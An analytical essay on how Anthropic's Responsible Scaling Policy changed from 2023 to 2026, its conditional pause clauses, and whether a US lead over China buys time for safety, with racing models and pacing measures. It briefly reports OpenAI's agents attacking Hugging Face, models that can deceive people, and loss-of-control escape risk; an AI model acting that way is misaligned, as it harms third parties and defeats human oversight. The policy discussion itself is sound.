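Under the first version, dated September 19, 2023, the conduct of others could excuse Anthropic from its promise to pause only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen the restrictions substantially if AI would help prevent the catastrophe. It would consult governments first and make its reasons public as far as possible.

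Few real situations would have met those conditions. A Chinese lab publishing a dangerous model probably would not have met them, and an American company about to overtake Anthropic certainly would not have. The exception was defensive and let Anthropic move faster if a stronger model could help stop a disaster, but not because it was losing customers or falling behind.

### The 2024 clause on a rival without safeguards

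Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on October 15, 2024. In it, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy now listed specific dangerous abilities, called Capability Thresholds, and the Required Safeguards for each.

A footnote in the Responsible Scaling Policy said that Anthropic might lower its Required Safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the existing danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and would press the US government to regulate them.

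The 2024 exception was much wider than the one from 2023, since it required only a careless developer at the frontier, not an emergency or a rogue state. Under it, Anthropic might relax its rules because its own caution could no longer prevent a catastrophe, whereas in 2023 it would have relaxed them to stop someone else from causing one.

Under the footnote, Anthropic still had to conclude that a rival had passed a capability threshold without safeguards before it could lower its own. If it could not tell what a rival was doing, its safeguards stayed in place. Anthropic kept this arrangement in two revisions, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), which both open with the same public commitment.

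### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026, and turned the exception for rivals into a condition of the promise. Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military uses of Claude at a meeting the same day, but Anthropic could hardly have rewritten the whole policy in response so quickly.

Anthropic's main reason was what it called a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so one developer can make its own models safe without making the world safe. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful ones "would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic granted that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

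Politics was another reason. The Edge Singapore quoted Anthropic's view that policymakers had shifted toward putting AI competition first. An executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

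Anthropic's experience partly supports its other complaint, that fixed lists of safeguards were too rigid. The 2023 policy required tests at least every three months. Anthropic found that this made its teams test often rather than well, and in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. It also dropped a rule on how large a safety margin its tests should leave below each threshold, because nobody could yet measure such margins with confidence.

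But the arguments against fixed lists don't justify making commitments depend on competitors. Anthropic could have replaced its lists with a flexible standard and promised to meet it whatever others did. It wrote such a standard, but for the most advanced models it offered the standard as a recommendation to the whole industry, and it said of its recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

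The standard is demanding. Once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to show that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it, that the developer's employees, including the chief executive, could not misuse it in that way, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic's plan for that stage is ambitious but easier to carry out. It includes research into stronger security, systematic tests of Claude's behavior, and records of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble.

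An appendix sets out when Anthropic will do more than this because of its competitors. It contains three promises:

- **The lead clause.** If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
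- **The matching clause.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- **The copying clause.** If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

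These promises do not cover a competitor that is close behind and either careless or not known by Anthropic to be careful. The 2024 policy kept Anthropic's safeguards in place when it was unsure about a rival, but under the rewritten policy Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case.

### The version in force in December 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, retains all three promises. It also includes an assurance that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even where none of the three applies. The assurance makes it harder for Anthropic to say later that it had never considered pausing, but it does not oblige the company to pause.

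| Version | What triggers restraint | Promised restraint | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A model becomes more dangerous than the safeguards can handle | Pause development and deployment | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state |
| 2.0 (October 2024) to 2.2 (May 2025) | A model passes a Capability Threshold | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may lower them if another developer passes the threshold without equivalent ones |
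| 3.0 (February 2026) | A highly capable model exists or is imminent | Delay if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all close competitors are careful | No promise to delay in other cases |
| 3.1 (April 2026) to 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, with a revised definition of "highly capable" | The same | The same, but Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" |

The definition of "highly capable" determines when the lead and matching clauses can apply, and Anthropic has revised it repeatedly. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April Anthropic clarified that the model must be able to double the rate at which AI capabilities improve, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity.

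The July version gives two ways to reach the threshold. Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress could double, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. If ordinary progress made models nine times more powerful a year, counting both chips and better methods, the doubled rate would be about 81 times a year, which is two ordinary years of progress in one. Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress declined so much that the overall pace stayed the same.

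In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amendment to its stock market listing papers that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain.

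The announcement therefore makes the appendix relevant but doesn't settle whether Anthropic is committed to a delay. The lead clause applies to a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and Anthropic may well be about to develop one, since it expects its next models to double the pace of progress. But it would also need clear evidence that neither OpenAI nor Google will soon do the same, and the three companies' models are close in strength. The matching clause requires strong evidence that all of Anthropic's close competitors could contain the risk, which would be hard to find after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most likely neither clause applies, leaving only Anthropic's promise to consider pausing. In the November filing, the company wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

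Anthropic also has trouble telling when its own models have crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the company's unpublished data and wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible the models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner notes that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that the policy requires. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic has also admitted that in the past it noticed a significant acceleration only afterward.

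Anthropic finds this very difficult even with its own records, and will find it harder with a competitor, because it would have to judge from outside whether OpenAI, or a lab in Beijing that publishes much less, was about to double its pace of progress. The lead and matching clauses both depend on such judgments, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether they apply.

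### Which rivals the clauses mean

The policy mentions a state as a dangerous developer only in the 2023 exception, which gives a rogue state as an example. The 2024 footnote covers any other developer at the frontier. The clauses now in force refer to "competitors" and do not name China or any other country, so they apply to a Chinese lab in the same way as to OpenAI or Google.

Anthropic's explanations of the rewrite are just as general. The introduction to version 3.0 refers to "other frontier AI developers", and the executive in Semafor's report spoke of "competitors". Anthropic may have had Chinese labs in mind, but its published argument doesn't depend on them, because three competing American companies would face the same collective action problem even if there were no Chinese AI.

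The current policy treats states as possible thieves of AI models. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their most advanced models against the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers within such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats. The recommended level of security would therefore fall if China joined, a point Anthropic seldom makes in its papers on competition with China. The policy also recommends that countries harmonize their rules to avoid "a race to the bottom".

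Because the clauses cover all competitors, the lead clause depends on how far Anthropic is ahead of all of them, not on how far the United States is ahead of China. Even if export controls put the United States two years ahead of China, the lead clause would not require Anthropic to delay while OpenAI was a month behind Anthropic.

A large lead over China could still trigger the matching clause, which depends on every competitor that has a highly capable model or will soon have one. If Chinese labs were two years behind, they would no longer count, so Anthropic would need evidence only about the remaining competitors, most of them American. Export controls would then have removed one possible obstacle to a promise of restraint. But they do not improve the safety practices of OpenAI, Google and any other company close to the frontier, and the promise would still depend on those practices.

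### Whether the rewrite broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic went back on its word. The commitments he lists as abandoned include a promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. Karnofsky says such specific commitments were a mistake and prefers public goals that the company aspires to meet.

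*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the rewrite, replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The company had also warned specifically that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself so that it could not give in to temptation later.

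Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about what Anthropic's supporters had led people to expect. One quoted an earlier description of such policies, in which a developer would delay its models "if needed" until its safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it would be odd to read this as meaning "unless other groups are not also delaying". But the same description also included a warning that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone, leaving responsible developers to keep promises that others ignored.

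The defenders are right that the 2024 footnote plainly warned readers that the promise was not absolute. But the footnote only allowed Anthropic to lower the safeguards for a threshold that a careless rival had passed. Anthropic did not justify its February 2026 rewrite by citing such an event. It changed the general rule in advance, for a situation that it said had not arisen. The policy allowed this change, but the change went further than the old exception.

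Anthropic's power to amend the policy thus matters more than any exception in it. Anthropic has used that power when no rival was involved. In May 2025, for example, it decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees who could steal a model made little difference to the danger from weapons, which depends more on how many people can use a model without its safeguards. Because Anthropic can amend the policy, the policy restrains it only as far as amending it is difficult. The main obstacle is the anger of its staff and supporters, though it must also persuade its board and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

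### What a conditional promise is worth

In a companion post, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic will keep pace with competitors even if a release is unsafe, and that it commits to safety only if it is in the lead. This slightly overstates the case, because the matching clause also promises a delay and does not require Anthropic to lead. He seems to have conflated that clause with the copying clause, which requires only an effort. But his main point stands, because Anthropic has promised no delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

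A pause under the lead clause also shrinks the lead that the clause depends on. If Anthropic were eight months ahead of everyone and counted three months as the smallest significant lead, the promise would stop binding it about five months into a pause if its rivals continued, whether or not the model was safe. Anthropic has not said how many months count as significant, so outsiders cannot work out how long a pause they could expect.

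Anthropic replies that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Part of this argument is about influence, which some evidence supports. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar safety frameworks since 2023, and reports that these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. An obscure lab would probably not have had that effect. But the other companies copied a policy with a much firmer promise to pause, so their example does not show that the conditional version will spread caution as well.

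The other part is about safety research. A developer that pauses keeps its staff, chips and existing models, and it can go on studying those models for some time. They might be too weak after two years to teach anyone much about the newest systems, but not after three months. Anthropic therefore has a good argument against promising to pause alone for an unlimited time, but a rather poor one against promising a short pause. It could have promised an unconditional pause of a few months and made only a longer one depend on competitors. Its voluntary delay in the autumn of 2026 suggests that it can manage something similar.

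Conditional promises, unlike unconditional ones, could also lead companies to restrain one another without a treaty. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all adopted the matching clause, each would have a reason to show the others that it was careful, because its own care would help to hold them back. Semafor reported that the heads of two of these companies have given the same reason for not slowing down alone, which suggests some room for such an arrangement. But the arrangement is fragile, because a single close competitor that refuses, or cannot prove that it is careful, releases everyone else from their promises. This becomes more likely as the number of companies near the frontier grows.

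### Testing the clauses on a careless rival

Suppose a Chinese lab publishes a model that can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and the model has no working safeguards. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to keep its own safeguards unless the release amounted to an extreme emergency. Under the 2024 footnote, it might have lowered them. In the current version, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it describes such plans as ones it expects to achieve "regardless of what any other company does". Critics who call the current version a general retreat overlook that it is stricter on this danger than the text it replaced.

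If the model's main skill is instead automating AI research, Anthropic may go ahead. The lead clause cannot apply because a competitor already has a highly capable model, and the matching clause cannot apply because that competitor is careless. One such competitor is enough to rule out both clauses, however careful OpenAI and Google are.

If Anthropic judged the risk from the whole industry to be high and went ahead partly because its own models added little to that risk, it would still have to say so in a Risk Report. The report would compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what the company had done to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP decide by themselves.

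This is a real check because it requires the Trust's approval, whereas changes to the policy require only consultation with the Trust. The duty to encourage regulation is weaker, since a company can meet it by supporting weak laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called a leaked bill drafted by the company "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law.

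Anthropic calls the comparison with other developers marginal risk analysis, and the argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants to build a weapon will use whichever model helps, so once one model without safeguards is freely available, a second adds little risk. Loss of control is different because each model can go wrong by itself. If two models each had an independent 5 percent chance (an invented number) of escaping control with catastrophic results, the chance that at least one would escape is 9.75 percent. The second model adds 4.75 percentage points, nearly as much as the 5 it would add if it were the only model.

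Anthropic has its conditions about rivals almost backwards. It promises to keep its weapons safeguards whatever others do, though a careless rival would make them much less useful. But its promise to delay at the automated research threshold depends on what rivals do, even though loss of control is one of the main dangers there and a rival's carelessness does little to excuse Anthropic's. Its best reply is that a careless developer with automated research could soon build something far more dangerous, and that the world would then need a more careful developer to have a strong model. This argument is close to the 2023 exception, and Anthropic could have kept that exception's strict conditions, such as consulting governments and showing that AI would help.

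If the careless lab is American, the clauses apply in the same way, but the argument for going ahead is weaker than when the lab is Chinese. Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The US government could stop an American company, with a new law if necessary, so the risk from that company's model becomes unavoidable only once the government has refused to act. No American authority can give orders to a lab in Beijing, and nobody can recall weights that the lab has published. Anthropic could reasonably promise to keep delaying while it asked the government to deal with a careless American lab, but the policy contains no such promise.

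The American case is also more likely, because American companies have the most capable models and one of them will probably be the first competitor to automate AI research. If that company is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell whether it is, the promises to delay will no longer hold, even before any Chinese lab comes close to automating AI research. Under the RSP, then, OpenAI or Google alone could give Anthropic an excuse for not pausing, so critics who say that warnings about China provide the excuse have the wrong rival in mind.

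## Whether a lead over China buys time for safety

Competition from OpenAI or Google is enough to release Anthropic from its promises to delay. If all the American companies slowed down together, that difficulty would disappear, but Chinese developers could still keep going. Anthropic's defenders say this is why a lead over China matters. In their view a lead makes caution affordable, so chip controls and safety promises serve the same end. The argument has four steps:

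1. When a rival is close behind, companies cut safety work to stay in front, and governments hesitate to regulate them.
2. A longer lead relieves that pressure.
3. Export controls lengthen the lead.
4. Export controls therefore make caution easier.

Anthropic argued in its May 2026 paper that a lead over China would buy time for safety. It expected a neck-and-neck race to push companies in the United States and China to release models without prudent testing, and it warned that governments might hold back from adopting safety rules "for fear of falling behind". It called for policies to give democracies a "safe, near-term lead".

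In September Amodei wrote that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the CCP, according to Bauschard, who quotes part of the passage. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thought those projects would either run the alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing" or avoid them and be able to dominate democracies militarily. The quoted description of US companies is odd, because the essay was prompted partly by OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Under Amodei's limit, every month that export controls add to the lead is another month by which American developers can slow down.

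Amodei's fear of China now determines how far he would slow AI development, but it was once his reason for not slowing down. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that people who opposed AI legislation because China would "just jump ahead" were "absolutely correct", though he was already looking for a way to have both safety rules and a lead. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (Puel, 2026) points out that in January 2026 he still thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on.

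### Whether close competition makes developers careless

Companies under pressure plausibly cut corners. In February 2026, Anthropic cited its competitors when it weakened its promise to pause, but its closest competitors are American. In its passage on neck-and-neck competition, Anthropic gives no example of an American company that skipped a test because of a Chinese lab. The figures it cites there show how poorly Chinese models refuse dangerous requests, not whether Chinese competition makes American companies less careful.

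Opponents of regulation have invoked China the whole time the United States was ahead, and it is hard to name a lead at which they would stop. If Chinese labs fell two years behind, the same people could say that new rules would throw away a hard-won advantage.

The caution that American companies showed in the autumn of 2026 also had causes unrelated to a longer lead. Amodei said he wrote his September essay because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents could do. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis from the research organization Forethought.

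The lead may still have helped. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) guessed that American companies had made distillation harder, that Chinese labs were falling behind as a result, and that Anthropic therefore worried less about them catching up. The guess fits the defenders' argument, which requires only that a lead makes caution possible. Companies may need something else, such as a frightening accident, to make them want to be cautious.

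### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates Anthropic, models the idea that a lead permits caution. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a capability, *c*, by chance, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

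Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from doing so is about *s* − Δ, because that is the chance that its AI works. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which is true when *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of

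*s* = Δ / *e*,

or complete safety if the gap is larger than the enmity.

With an invented gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the gap grows to 0.4, safety rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20 percent, as Anthropic's defenders would expect.

But enmity matters as much as the gap. If the policy that widened the gap to 0.4 also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, safety would fall to 0.5 and the risk would rise to 50 percent, worse than at the start. Chip controls could plausibly do both, because they hold China back and anger it. Anthropic's arguments about China can raise enmity too, since enmity measures how bad each side thinks the other's victory would be. An American developer that believes more firmly that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe needs a larger lead before it can justify being careful.

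The number of teams also matters, because the more teams there are, the closer the top two are likely to be. When differences in capability count for as much as differences in safety and enmity is 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 67 percent risk of disaster with two teams and 83 percent with five. Chip controls would reduce the number of teams if they kept Chinese labs out of contention.

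The model simplifies by assuming that teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another later. It also assumes that a leader gains nothing by winning sooner or by a wider margin, so the leader turns its whole advantage into safety, which real companies may not do. The gap that matters is between the leader and the second-place team, which for an American company is usually another American company.

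### Why one company cannot spend the national lead

Suppose an American company is nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab and two months ahead of its nearest American rival. These numbers are illustrative but close to Amodei's. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes from the November essay, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

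If the company alone pauses development, its American rival catches up after two months. The company can keep pausing, but it has lost its lead, and the rival keeps advancing the frontier. The American lead over China falls from nine months to seven and stays there because the rival is moving as fast as the Chinese lab, but the company cannot use those seven months.

If a law or agreement holds back all American companies at once, the same company can delay for up to nine months before the Chinese lab catches up. Slowing down instead of stopping would spread out the delay without adding to it. At half speed, the company would use up its lead in 18 months and finish nine months behind where it would otherwise have been.

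Now suppose that tighter chip controls add six months to the lead over China:

| Longest delay before a rival draws level | China 9 months behind | China 15 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down alone | 2 months | 2 months |
| All American companies slow down together | 9 months | 15 months |

The tighter controls give a company extra time for safety only if something also restrains its American rivals. Restraining those rivals would give it seven more months even if the controls stayed as they are.

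Amodei's September plan allows for this. Its second step is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. So far the American companies have no such limits. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but it has no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI, as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the accountability of AI companies, states that each company can currently slow its own pace but not that of the others.

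Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to measure how much a common rule would achieve. His model covers the takeoff period, from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at one lab ruins them all, but each lab has its own reason to hurry because finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize.

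| Gan's scenario | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four labs race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs follow a common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs follow a common rule without a time limit | 69 months | 6% |

The starting values of 18 months and 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, so the percentages are not predictions. Gan's model includes only domestic labs. But if the fourth lab were Chinese and chip controls forced it out of the race, takeoff would last about three months longer and the risk would fall by 6 percentage points. If the remaining three labs followed a common rule, the risk would fall by another 28 points, even if fear of China limited the delay to a year. Gan did not use the model this way, and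 the comparison is rough, but it leads to the same conclusion as the simpler arithmetic, that chip controls do little for caution unless American companies also restrain one another.

### How long a lead would last

The example assumes that Chinese labs would continue at the same speed while American labs stood still. Chinese labs would probably slow down, because they would have weaker American models to distill and worse methods to steal, as the AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites the group's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead but that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the frontier halted. If Chinese progress slowed by a third, a nine-month lead would last thirteen and a half months.

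The United States could also use up its lead in models and still keep its advantage in chips. Parrack puts that advantage at about nine to one between the two countries, and at about 3.5 to one between a leading American lab and its Chinese counterpart. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but with diminishing returns, so Parrack estimates that the American lab would do research about 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. At that rate, an American lab that had let a Chinese one catch up would regain its nine-month lead in about ten months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 blog post, offered a similar defense of safety rules, estimating that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years.

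This is the best version of the case for controls, because owners keep their chips while they pause. But if American labs can do research almost twice as fast and are still only months ahead, the likely reason is that Chinese labs copy much of what they do. A lead that can be copied provides little time for caution, even with a large advantage in chips. Parrack accepts that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models or stealing their weights, and he wants the companies to use the time they gain by pacing to improve their security.

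Using up the whole lead also carries a risk. If American companies hold back until China catches up, they create the close race that the lead was supposed to prevent, at a time when the models are more powerful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint between countries, warns that domestic rules can raise the risk to the world in this way if they slow development mainly toward the end of takeoff. Rules that reserve a minimum share of compute for other uses would spread the delay more evenly. A prudent government would also keep some months of the lead in reserve, so the usable lead is shorter than the measured one.

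Nobody can measure the lead very well, either. The AI Futures Project's range starts at four months, and Amodei's ends at twelve. Bauschard also asks what the lead is supposed to be in, which makes it harder to measure. If democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, someone has to decide how long the lead is. An official who feared China more than accidents could choose the four-month figure and leave hardly any time for safety.

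### What Anthropic has done with its lead

Anthropic's main steps since September have been giving outside evaluators access to its work, promising a short wait before it uses new models in its own research, and delaying a training run.

Anthropic started with outside evaluators, committing in September to give a team from an organization such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how Anthropic trains them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

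This takes away little of Anthropic's lead, but it could make a joint slowdown easier. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Pausing together is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams take greater risks when they know how capable everyone is. Those teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. AI companies release new models every few months and can respond to what they learn, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation. However, evaluators at Anthropic cannot tell the company what OpenAI is hiding.

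The 14-day wait, which Anthropic has committed to as an experiment, is its first attempt at something Amodei wants the law to require. In November he proposed that a model with significantly greater capabilities should not be used to help build future models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Such a wait would interrupt recursive self-improvement by giving people time to study each new model before using it in the research.

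Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain, and Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

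| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Anthropic's wait of 14 days | It applies throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two milestones |
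| The six-week training delay | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days until models have dangerous capabilities |

These are the middle values of wide ranges, and Lifland calls the assumption about the legal wait generous. A real law might cover only major new models, which would let companies keep improving their tools in between. He also thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low.

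The last estimate looks surprisingly small, plausibly because Anthropic's researchers could keep looking for better methods after the company postponed the training run. The run could then use those methods when it started. Waiting to use new models interferes with the research itself, and does so again with every new model, so 14 days of waiting could delay dangerous AI for longer than six weeks without pretraining.

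Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. A six-week delay may well matter to a company that is two months ahead of its nearest rival and has customers waiting for its next model. It can also give Anthropic time to protect the model from theft, a benefit that the estimate of two to three days does not include. But a delay that postpones dangerous capabilities by a few days uses almost none of the American lead over China, so it is very little evidence of whether Anthropic would use that lead.

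Outsiders cannot yet tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter noted that, by Amodei's account, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. The embedded evaluators are well placed to settle this, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

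### Whether companies spend their leads

Critics can object that whoever has a lead tends to keep it rather than use it to slow down. The Manhattan Project is one precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The United States was still at war with Japan, so the comparison is not exact, but the project did not slow down, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because of the finding.

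Critics can cite Anthropic's own statements. In May Anthropic wanted to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months and use it to deter aggression, shape the rules for AI and negotiate with China from strength. All these uses require the United States to stay ahead, but using the lead to slow down for safety means letting China catch up. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A common rule could preserve the order among American companies, but it could preserve the lead over China only if Chinese developers slowed down as much as the Americans did. In that case, the length of the lead would not limit the slowdown.

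Financial pressure also works against slowing down. The Information estimates that Anthropic entered into compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. *Who Can Say No?* cites this estimate as evidence that investors have bet on speed. Karpf points out that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market when it called for a slowdown. A company that rents or buys chips can still slow its research and use the chips to serve customers. But investors who paid for growth will be unhappy if the next model is a year late.

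In Gan's model, even a lab that is already ahead gains from going faster. Each of three evenly matched labs has a one-in-three chance of the prize. If one has a year's head start, its chance is 55 percent, and a bigger lead would raise it further. *Racing to the Precipice* is too optimistic on this point, because its leader gains nothing from a lead larger than it needs to win.

Fudenberg and Koh give a reason to think a leader might stop anyway. In their model of two competing firms, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger to both firms grows as capabilities outrun it. When the danger is great enough, a profit-seeking leader will race to a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. When the danger is small, both firms race. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, depending largely on what each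 firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

If they are right, whether a company uses its lead to make time for safety depends mostly on how dangerous it thinks its models are. Amodei's change of mind after the Hugging Face incident fits that pattern. Anthropic also has less need to stay in front than it sometimes suggests. It says that leading the industry helps it spread good safety practices, but Amodei admits in a footnote that a company can do this to some extent without leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason to doubt that racing to set a good example is worthwhile, because it also encourages others to race.

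Anthropic has made some sacrifices while several rivals were close behind, which is more than most theories of competition would predict. But it has not yet given up enough to show what it would do with a year's lead.

### Whether a year or two would be enough

Even if a company used its whole lead to slow down, it might not gain enough time. Lifland writes that getting the risk "very small" would probably take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI that is smarter than people. The AI Futures Project therefore favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying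 to slow China down. That fallback is close to what Amodei recommends.

Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in interesting ways, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Safety researchers can therefore learn much more in a month now than they could three years ago.

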